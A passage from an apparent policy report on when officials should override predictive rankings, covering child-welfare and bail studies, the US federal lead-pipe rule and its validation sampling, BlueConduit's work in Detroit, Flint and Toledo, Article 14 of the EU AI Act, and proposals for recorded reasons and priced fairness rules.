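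The trial's results also warrant caution because Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool and supplied the random assignments, and the trial belongs to a wider research programme that she helps to lead. A coding error affected the randomization of a few children, and the researchers corrected for it. They also report that a software problem had made their earlier finding on inequality between groups look highly significant when it was not. The trial still suggests that the score reduced investigations of low-risk Black children, but only 170 Black children took part.

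### Other trials from 2026

In a second randomized trial, by contrast, supervisors' decisions moved closer to the model's ranking. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) describes the trial, in which supervisors in Northampton County received a score for some of 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. They used it to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Foster-care placements and services increased for the children with the highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

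Later reports are a less reliable measure than hospital visits because teachers and doctors differ in how readily they report a family, and because moving a child into foster care changes who sees the child each day. In Colorado, hospital visits fell but repeat reports did not fall significantly. Both trials are therefore evidence that a score can help, but they used different measures of benefit.

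The benefits of showing child-welfare workers a risk score may not last. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) covers about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023 in a large county in the western United States, where a technical limitation let workers see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. When the score was available, workers investigated fewer low-risk reports and assigned more cases to a less intrusive track. The effects were small, did not extend to high-risk reports and faded over time.

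Haim and Vaithianathan think office routines and workers' discretion limited the score's influence. Workers may also have learned from the morning scores and applied the lesson in the afternoon, which would shrink the difference between the meetings even if the tool remained useful. The study measured decisions rather than harm to children, so it can't show whether the fading effect mattered.

### When individual overrides help

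An override needs information that the model lacks, and that information has to help predict the outcome. The Colorado workers knew that the score left out the current allegation, which was plainly relevant. Bail judges also had information beyond the score, yet most did worse when they acted on it. A defendant's manner in court may feel informative without predicting anything. Telling staff which facts the model uses probably helps them avoid counting those facts twice.

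Feedback may explain some of the difference between good and bad overrides. A tax inspector who completes an audit learns how much the firm had concealed. A bail judge may hear when someone she released commits a crime, but she can never learn that someone she detained would have caused no trouble. She therefore learns to be too cautious, and one violent case can outweigh hundreds of uneventful releases in her judgment. Officials who value buildings presumably seldom learn the true market price.

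None of the studies varied the feedback that officials received, so this explanation remains a conjecture. A court could test it cheaply by sending half of its judges, chosen at random, a regular summary of how their overrides had turned out. Pipe crews get better feedback. A crew that digs at an address it chose itself finds out the same day whether it was right, although it learns nothing about the address it skipped.

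Officials also need to be able to detect the model's errors. Allegheny's workers could spot a missing history by comparing a score with the file, but no single score revealed the fault in Chicago's restaurant model. Case-by-case overrides therefore suit errors that are large, visible and confined to a few sites.

### Why these studies do not measure political pressure

The 90 per cent figure for bail judges comes from professionals deciding single cases. It is weak evidence about allocation rules or discarding a model, as Flint did in 2018, and it does not show that nine in ten politically driven overrides are harmful.

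The data also record that an official departed from the algorithm, but not why. The bail results therefore combine decisions based on sound hunches, prejudice, fear of the newspapers and error. Angelova and colleagues could treat any increase in misconduct as a mistake because preventing misconduct was the only aim the law allowed judges. A mayor, however, may lawfully prefer equal treatment of neighbourhoods to a higher hit rate. Counting the violations that inspectors miss as a result measures the effect of that preference, but it doesn't show that the mayor predicted badly.

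The judges who became harsher after a violent case may have been protecting themselves from blame as much as misjudging risk. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive an algorithm's recommendation. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. She argues that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision, which makes sense if a judge can defend an unpopular release by pointing to the recommendation. A public works director who has to tell a councillor that no crews are coming this month may be able to use a model's recommendation in the same way.

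Researchers in Senegal looked for improper motives and found that the scoring rule did not reduce corruption in tax audits and that collusion did not explain officials' errors in valuing property. These findings may not apply to a councillor's demand for visible work before an election, which is a different pressure from a taxpayer's bribe.

Researchers cannot randomly assign councillors' phone calls, and an agency under political pressure has little reason to let them study it. They could still use the timing of elections. If inspectors depart from the ranking more often in the months before a vote, and mostly in closely contested wards, politics is a likely cause.

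## Laws, contracts and records that govern departures from a ranking

Few agencies will ever run an experiment on their own overrides, but most could record them well enough for outsiders to judge. Lead pipe replacement in the United States is a good example of how rules on overrides work, because predictive models have spread beyond Flint to cities including Detroit, Denver and San Antonio, according to Accelerator for America's *Machine Learning for Lead Line Replacement*.

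### What the federal lead-pipe rule requires

Under the federal rule of 1991, a water system had to start replacing its lead lines only if its tap samples failed the federal lead standard, as NRDC's *American Water Works Association v. EPA (Lead and Copper Rule Improvements)* explains. In October 2024 EPA issued the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, which require almost every system to replace its lead lines, in most cases by the end of 2037. Systems must also replace any galvanized steel line that is or ever was downstream of a lead one, because the steel can collect lead over time.

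Each system had to compile a first inventory of its service lines by October 2024. It must submit an improved version by 1 November 2027 and then update it every year. Systems list a line as "unknown" if its material has not been established, and most have until the end of 2037 to identify all such lines, according to EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026).

EPA's rule on lead pipes lets each water system largely decide which lines to replace first. Every system with lines that are lead or of unknown material must write a replacement plan, including a strategy for setting the order. The strategy must consider known lead lines and the community's characteristics, such as where the people most sensitive to lead live. Some commenters on the draft wanted schools, hospitals, nursing homes and disadvantaged households to come first everywhere. EPA declined because it judged that each community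 is better placed to set its own priorities. Systems must publish their plans and update them annually, and those serving more than 50,000 people must post them online.

A city can therefore comply by following a model's ranking, and probably also by following its own schedule of road works. This constrains the city much less than the priority list the court imposed on Flint. But residents still get a written strategy they can compare with where the crews go.

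### Whether a prediction can stand in for a dig

A water system may use a model's prediction to classify a line as non-lead if the state regulator approves the method. In August 2026, EPA encouraged water systems to use such models, including AI-based ones, and states to allow them.

In EPA's simplest example, which needs no machine learning, a water system picks a neighbourhood where one builder put up the houses at about the same time and inspects a random sample of the service lines whose material is unknown. If none contains lead, the system asks the state to let it classify the rest as non-lead. If some do, the system may have to divide the area differently or use another method.

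EPA treats officials' own knowledge in much the same way. Its guidance gives the example of an invented operator, John Smith, who has seen more than 200 excavated lines in 23 years, none of them lead. Three colleagues who saw about 300 others report the same. Smith signs a statement saying so, and the state lets his water system classify every line as non-lead if it then inspects a random 20 per cent of them. Flint could have handled its dispute over the newer neighbourhoods of University Park and Smith Village this way. Officials were sure that the pipes there were copper, and a random sample would have tested their belief at a fraction of the cost of digging everywhere.

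The random check is called validation, and EPA (2024) sets out the steps. The water system first lists the lines it has classified as non-lead on weaker evidence, including predictions, staff experience and an inspection at only one point. It leaves out lines that records show were installed after lead was banned, lines it has already replaced and lines visually inspected at two or more points. It then draws a random sample and inspects each sampled line at two points, one on the public part and one on the private part if ownership is split.

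Flint's officials stopped using hydrovacs in 2018 because inspecting a pipe through a single small hole could miss lead farther along. Under the federal rule, an inspection at one point still counts as evidence, and the random sample shows how often such inspections are wrong.

Systems with fewer than 1,500 lines on the list must inspect 20 per cent of them. Larger systems need between 322 and 384 inspections, however many lines they have. The top figure matches the usual formula for estimating a share to within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence:

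1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05² = 384

The formula assumes the worst case, in which half the lines are lead. The same sample gives a more precise estimate when defects are rare. If none of the 384 lines is lead, the true share is probably below 0.8 per cent. In a city with 100,000 lines on the list, that could still mean nearly 800 lead lines.

The check has weaknesses. If a resident refuses access, the water system replaces that home with another chosen at random. In Flint, hazardous lines were unusually common at the addresses that crews reached last, many of which had been hard to enter. A sample that drops such homes could make a model look more accurate than it is. Most systems also have until the end of 2034 to finish validation, so a household with a misclassified lead line could go years without the annual warning that owners of lead and unknown lines receive. EPA leaves states to decide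 what a system must do if its sample turns up lead.

States can also be stricter. In guidance that Massachusetts has since revised, the state's environmental regulator, MassDEP, rejected models trained on other water systems' data. It also reserved the right to make systems use other methods to confirm every line a model had identified. Rejecting other systems' data makes sense because the link between a house's age and its pipes depends on local builders and plumbing codes.

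Residents can also challenge a classification. If a resident tells the water system that her line is wrongly listed, it must offer within 30 days to inspect the line, but the rule sets no deadline for the inspection itself. The inspection can be a video call or a photograph of the pipe.

### The lawsuit over the rule

The American Water Works Association, which represents utilities, has asked a federal appeals court to strike the rule down. The court heard the case on 30 September 2026, and the rule remains in force. Kutzing and McProud estimate in *Challenges to the LCRI* that a decision may come in spring 2027, though the court has no deadline.

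The judges asked almost entirely about the private part of the line. EPA may regulate only what a public water system controls. The utilities argue that having access to a pipe on private land is different from controlling it, and that control means something closer to ownership. EPA counters that a system includes any line its operator has access to replace. Kutzing and McProud, who advise utilities for an engineering firm, thought neither side had fully persuaded the judges.

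The utilities also object that there are too few workers to finish in ten years and that the cost, which they estimate at more than $100 billion, is too high. According to the Daily Herald, EPA replies that it studied data from dozens of utilities and found that the vast majority could finish in ten years or less.

If the utilities win their argument about control, many cities might have to replace only the public part of each line. A single risk score for the whole line would then send crews to homes where only the private part was lead. Flint's model avoided this problem by estimating the risk for each part separately.

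### BlueConduit's record

Jacob Abernethy and Eric Schwartz, who led the modelling in Flint, founded BlueConduit in 2019. Abernethy said that by early 2021 the company had contracts with organizations governing 50 cities.

Detroit hired BlueConduit in 2021. The city had about 300,000 service lines and believed that 120,000 were lead. BlueConduit used inspections at 384 locations, along with parcel and permit records, and lowered the estimate to about 80,000. If those locations were chosen at random, a sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13,000 lines either way, so the city's old figure was almost certainly too high. It is much harder to identify which homes have lead than to estimate the city's total from a sample. About 100 of the 384 lines would have been lead, which is a small number for learning how streets differ.

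Excavating every line in Detroit to identify it would have cost $165 million, according to Accelerator for America, which promotes local infrastructure projects. The group expects the technology to save the city hundreds of millions of dollars by reducing exploratory digging, but that is more than all the digging would have cost.

BlueConduit says its models usually flag 80 to 90 per cent of all lead lines, and that 80 to 90 per cent of the lines they flag are lead. A ranking that accurate is very useful for deciding where to dig first, but it misses too many lead lines to be used for deciding where to stop. In a city with Detroit's estimated 80,000 lead lines, the model would miss between 8,000 and 16,000. If the city classified all the unflagged lines as non-lead, between 4 and 7 per cent of them would be lead, and a random sample of 384 would include between 14 and 28 lead lines. To avoid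 this, the city would have to set a much lower cut-off for non-lead and leave lines with middling scores as "unknown". The federal rule lets a water system label such lines "unknown, likely lead" and investigate them first.

Slides in BlueConduit's *Technologies for Lead Service Line Inventories and Mapping* (2022) report hit rates of 71 per cent for a ranking based only on a home's age, 81 per cent for one using ten characteristics and 89 per cent for one using all of them. If these figures refer to Flint, where 41 per cent of lines proved hazardous, age alone delivers about three-fifths of the full model's improvement over random choice. A small town that knows when its houses were built could get much of the benefit without buying a model.

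The best outside check on BlueConduit's method is still Flint, where contractors working for the city had a far higher hit rate in 2019 at homes on the court's list than at homes off it. After 20,000 excavations, about 40 per cent of Flint's lines had proved to be lead or galvanized, not the roughly 50 per cent that BlueConduit reports on its website. The company also says its model saved the city tens of millions of dollars by avoiding unnecessary digs, but Flint later checked nearly every address, including those the model scored low, so most of those digs were only postponed.

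BlueConduit also has an interest in how water systems read the federal rule. In *EPA's new LCRI tips documents* (McGrath, 2026), the company calls EPA's August guidance a "direct endorsement" of predictive modelling. The guidance encourages models, but a state must still approve each one, and a random check normally follows. In March 2025, EPA said it did not endorse any one technique for identifying lead lines over another (EPA, 2025).

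### Toledo's public map

Toledo, Ohio, about 100 miles from Flint, had about 100,500 service lines and had verified the materials of fewer than 1 per cent. It expected to spend 30 years replacing an estimated 30,000 lead lines. In October 2020 the city, local activists and the non-profit Freshwater Future jointly won a $200,000 EPA grant to use BlueConduit's model.

The partners wanted to avoid the mistrust that had surrounded the work in Flint, where residents complained in 2018 that crews did a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. Freshwater Future planned to use the predictions to decide which residents to approach first about water filters and permission to dig. Toledo held public meetings and put the predictions on a searchable map, so residents could look up the probability of lead at their address and at least see why crews might skip it.

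City officials thought this worked. Mayor Wade Kapszukiewicz said the administration was surprised by how much residents at the meetings cared about lead pipes and made the pipes its top priority, according to BlueConduit's *Toledo Announces City-wide Lead Service Line Replacement Plan*. Mark Riley, who ran the city's water distribution, told BlueConduit that the maps had won residents over. He also credited the predictions with helping to raise more than $10 million, and the city hoped to finish replacing the pipes in about seven years instead of 30, according to Municipal Sewer & Water's *A Faster Fix for Lead Water Lines* (2022).

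By December 2025, Toledo knew of only about 100 remaining lead lines on the customers' side, out of roughly 100,000, according to City of Toledo's *Important Notice from Public Utilities* (2025). The model was only partly responsible for this result. Crews replacing the city's water meters also inspected the customer's part of the line at all but about 6,000 properties, so nobody had to ask residents to accept a prediction that their pipes were safe. Flint's mayor had wanted to give every household the same certainty in 2018, but she tried to do it by digging trenches.

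Lead is still more common on the city's side of the line. Toledo uses the model's predictions to set priorities for testing and replacement, but the city's *Program Overview* explains that it mostly replaces those pipes when it is already digging up a street for road or water-main works. The road schedule therefore effectively allocates replacements by convenience. Opening a street once is cheaper than opening it twice, but families on a street with good pavement and old pipes may wait longer.

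Toledo's experience is encouraging but weak evidence that public maps prevent political overrides. The city had new money and a separate reason to visit almost every home, so its officials had less need to tell anyone to wait.

### The power to disregard a model

General laws on AI that address overrides mostly aim to make sure that a person can reject what a system recommends.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, and disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation. Article 14 does not require them to explain these decisions.

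Many inspection rankings probably fall outside the Act's high-risk category. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and the preamble gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. A program used to choose which street to dig up next probably doesn't qualify, because it does not run the water supply. A regulator could argue more plausibly that ranking power lines by wildfire risk directly protects people and property. Restaurant inspections are not on the list, and under the preamble, tools for tax authorities' administrative proceedings should not count as law enforcement. Even a listed system can fall outside the category if it only does preparatory work for a human decision and does not profile individuals.

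The EU has also postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for the uses on this list and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the change in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in July 2026, the month the amending law took effect.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget gave US federal agencies similar instructions in April 2025, in memorandum M-25-21. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test and monitor these systems, train the staff who use them and provide human oversight. The memorandum could apply to a federal safety inspectorate such as OSHA, but it does not bind cities or private utilities.

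### Green's case against relying on individual overseers

Rules like Article 14 assume that people can tell when to overrule an algorithm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for human oversight, including documents on the child-welfare tool in Allegheny County. Twenty of them ban or restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, which is the least strict approach. Among the stricter policies, a Washington State law requires "meaningful human review" of certain decisions based on facial recognition.

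Green argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies make matters worse, because they let agencies justify adopting faulty algorithms by pointing to a safeguard that does not work. If something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can blame the clerk who approved the output.

He proposes that an agency explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency would need approval before using the algorithm. He does not want to ban algorithms or remove people from these decisions.

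The bail study supports Green's first criticism, since most judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The child-welfare studies are evidence against it, particularly Colorado's randomized trial, which came out after his article. Green could fairly answer that he wants agencies to produce this kind of evidence. But the trial suggests that human oversight can work when staff know what the model leaves out.

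A harder problem for Green's proposal is that institutions also override models. In Flint, the mayor and the city's contractor discarded the model, and residents had asked for some of what replaced it, so a public review in early 2018 might well have approved the change. Green's procedure also applies only when an agency adopts an algorithm. An agency that drops one, or never had one, can use a worse method without justifying it to anyone. The remedy would be to require the same written justification, with an estimate of the consequences, whenever an agency adopts, changes or abandons a way of choosing sites.

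### Contract terms

Flint's experience gives no reason to expect a contractor to ask for a predecessor's data unprompted, since AECOM never took up the offer of the model's database. A contract could make the handover a condition of the first payment and list the items: the inspection results, the current scores, the code that produced them and the old records. The federal rule already covers part of this proposal. It requires the water system to update a public inventory every year, which a new contractor can now start from, but the inventory does not have to include risk scores.

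Contracts could also reward contractors for choosing addresses well. Flint's early contractors earned $2,500 for digging up a copper line, so they had little reason to avoid one. A fixed hit-rate target would be a poor remedy, because hit rates fall as fewer lead lines remain, as happened in Flint.

A better target would be the number of finds expected from following the ranking. Suppose a contractor excavates 200 lines in a month. The scores of the 200 highest-ranked homes that had given consent add up to 120 expected finds. The scores of the homes the contractor chose add up to 90, and the crews find 84. The contractor's choices account for 30 of the 36 missing finds, and bad luck or scores that were too high account for the other six. The city could charge the contractor for the 30, except where it had approved the departure. If the crews had found 125 instead, they evidently had information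 that the model lacked, and the city should pay them a bonus and ask what it was.

Such a contract term needs a calibrated model, scores produced by someone other than the contractor, and an exception for exploratory inspections.

### Written reasons

PG&E's corrective plan is the clearest real example of a written record of overrides, since managers had to fill in a form and get a committee's approval to change the work list. The federal lead-pipe rule is narrower, requiring a water system to document the reason when it skips a line because it cannot get access. If the system needs the owner's consent, it must first make four attempts to get it, using at least two methods of communication, according to McGrath. It must also return if the obstacle goes away. Flint's efforts to reach unresponsive residents in 2020 would often not have met this standard.

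A fuller record, which remains a proposal, would have officials choose from a short list of reasons: no access, new information about the site, a shorter journey, a resident's request, or an instruction from an elected official. It would also give the name of the person who decided, the site that lost its place, and both sites' scores. Having to write "councillor asked" may make an official hesitate, but the main benefit is that analysts could later compare the hit rate for each reason with the scores.

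Learning which kinds of reason to trust takes a fair number of cases. If officials cite new information for 100 sites with an average score of 0.3, the model predicts about 30 defects, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 21 to 39. A single inspector may never make enough overrides to learn which reasons are reliable, but a department can do so within a year or two.

### Random checks and results by district

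Federal validation reserves some inspections for random choice, and it rightly samples the lines a model has cleared, because nobody would otherwise visit them. But most systems have to do it only once. A continuing programme could be small. If 10 per cent of the sites in a supposedly safe district have the defect, 30 random inspections have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one. If only 3 per cent do, it takes about 100 inspections for a similar chance.

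Publishing results by district would let outsiders detect an unannounced allocation rule. In Flint, excavation reports required by the settlement showed that crews had dug far more often in a ward with almost no lead than in one with a lot of it. The federal rule requires totals only for the whole system, but it also requires a public inventory of individual lines, so a determined resident could add up the results for her own ward. Agencies could make this unnecessary by publishing monthly figures for each district, including visits, finds, the number of finds the scores predicted, and sites still waiting.

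Hit rates for small districts would need careful interpretation, since a ward with eight visits can have a rate of zero by chance. Publishing restaurant or child-welfare results in such detail could also identify people or businesses. This is less of a concern with pipes that already appear on a public map.

### Fairness rules with a stated cost

Detroit has replaced lead service lines neighbourhood by neighbourhood since 2023. The city says it favours areas with many pre-1945 homes, children, older people and low-income households. Anyone can check whether crews are following this rule. Because old houses are more likely to have lead pipes, crews probably find nearly as many as they would by strictly following a ranking of predicted likelihood. The city could confirm this by comparing the expected finds under each approach.

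Publishing the expected cost of a fairness rule before adopting it is a proposal, but the calculation is easy once a city has calibrated scores. In the invented city from the start, with 100 visits and five wards, officials could guarantee each ward a minimum number of visits and assign the rest by the ranking:

| Guaranteed visits per ward | Expected finds | Finds given up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pure ranking) | 70 | 0 |
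| 5 | 66 | 4 |
| 10 | 62 | 8 |
| 15 | 55 | 15 |
| 20 (equal shares) | 48 | 22 |

The first ten guaranteed visits reduced the number of defects found by eight. The next ten reduced it by another 14, a larger drop because some wards run out of higher-scoring sites. A council that wants crews to be seen in every ward could achieve that with a guarantee of five visits. If it insists on 20, it should have to explain why the extra visits justify leaving 18 more defects undiscovered.
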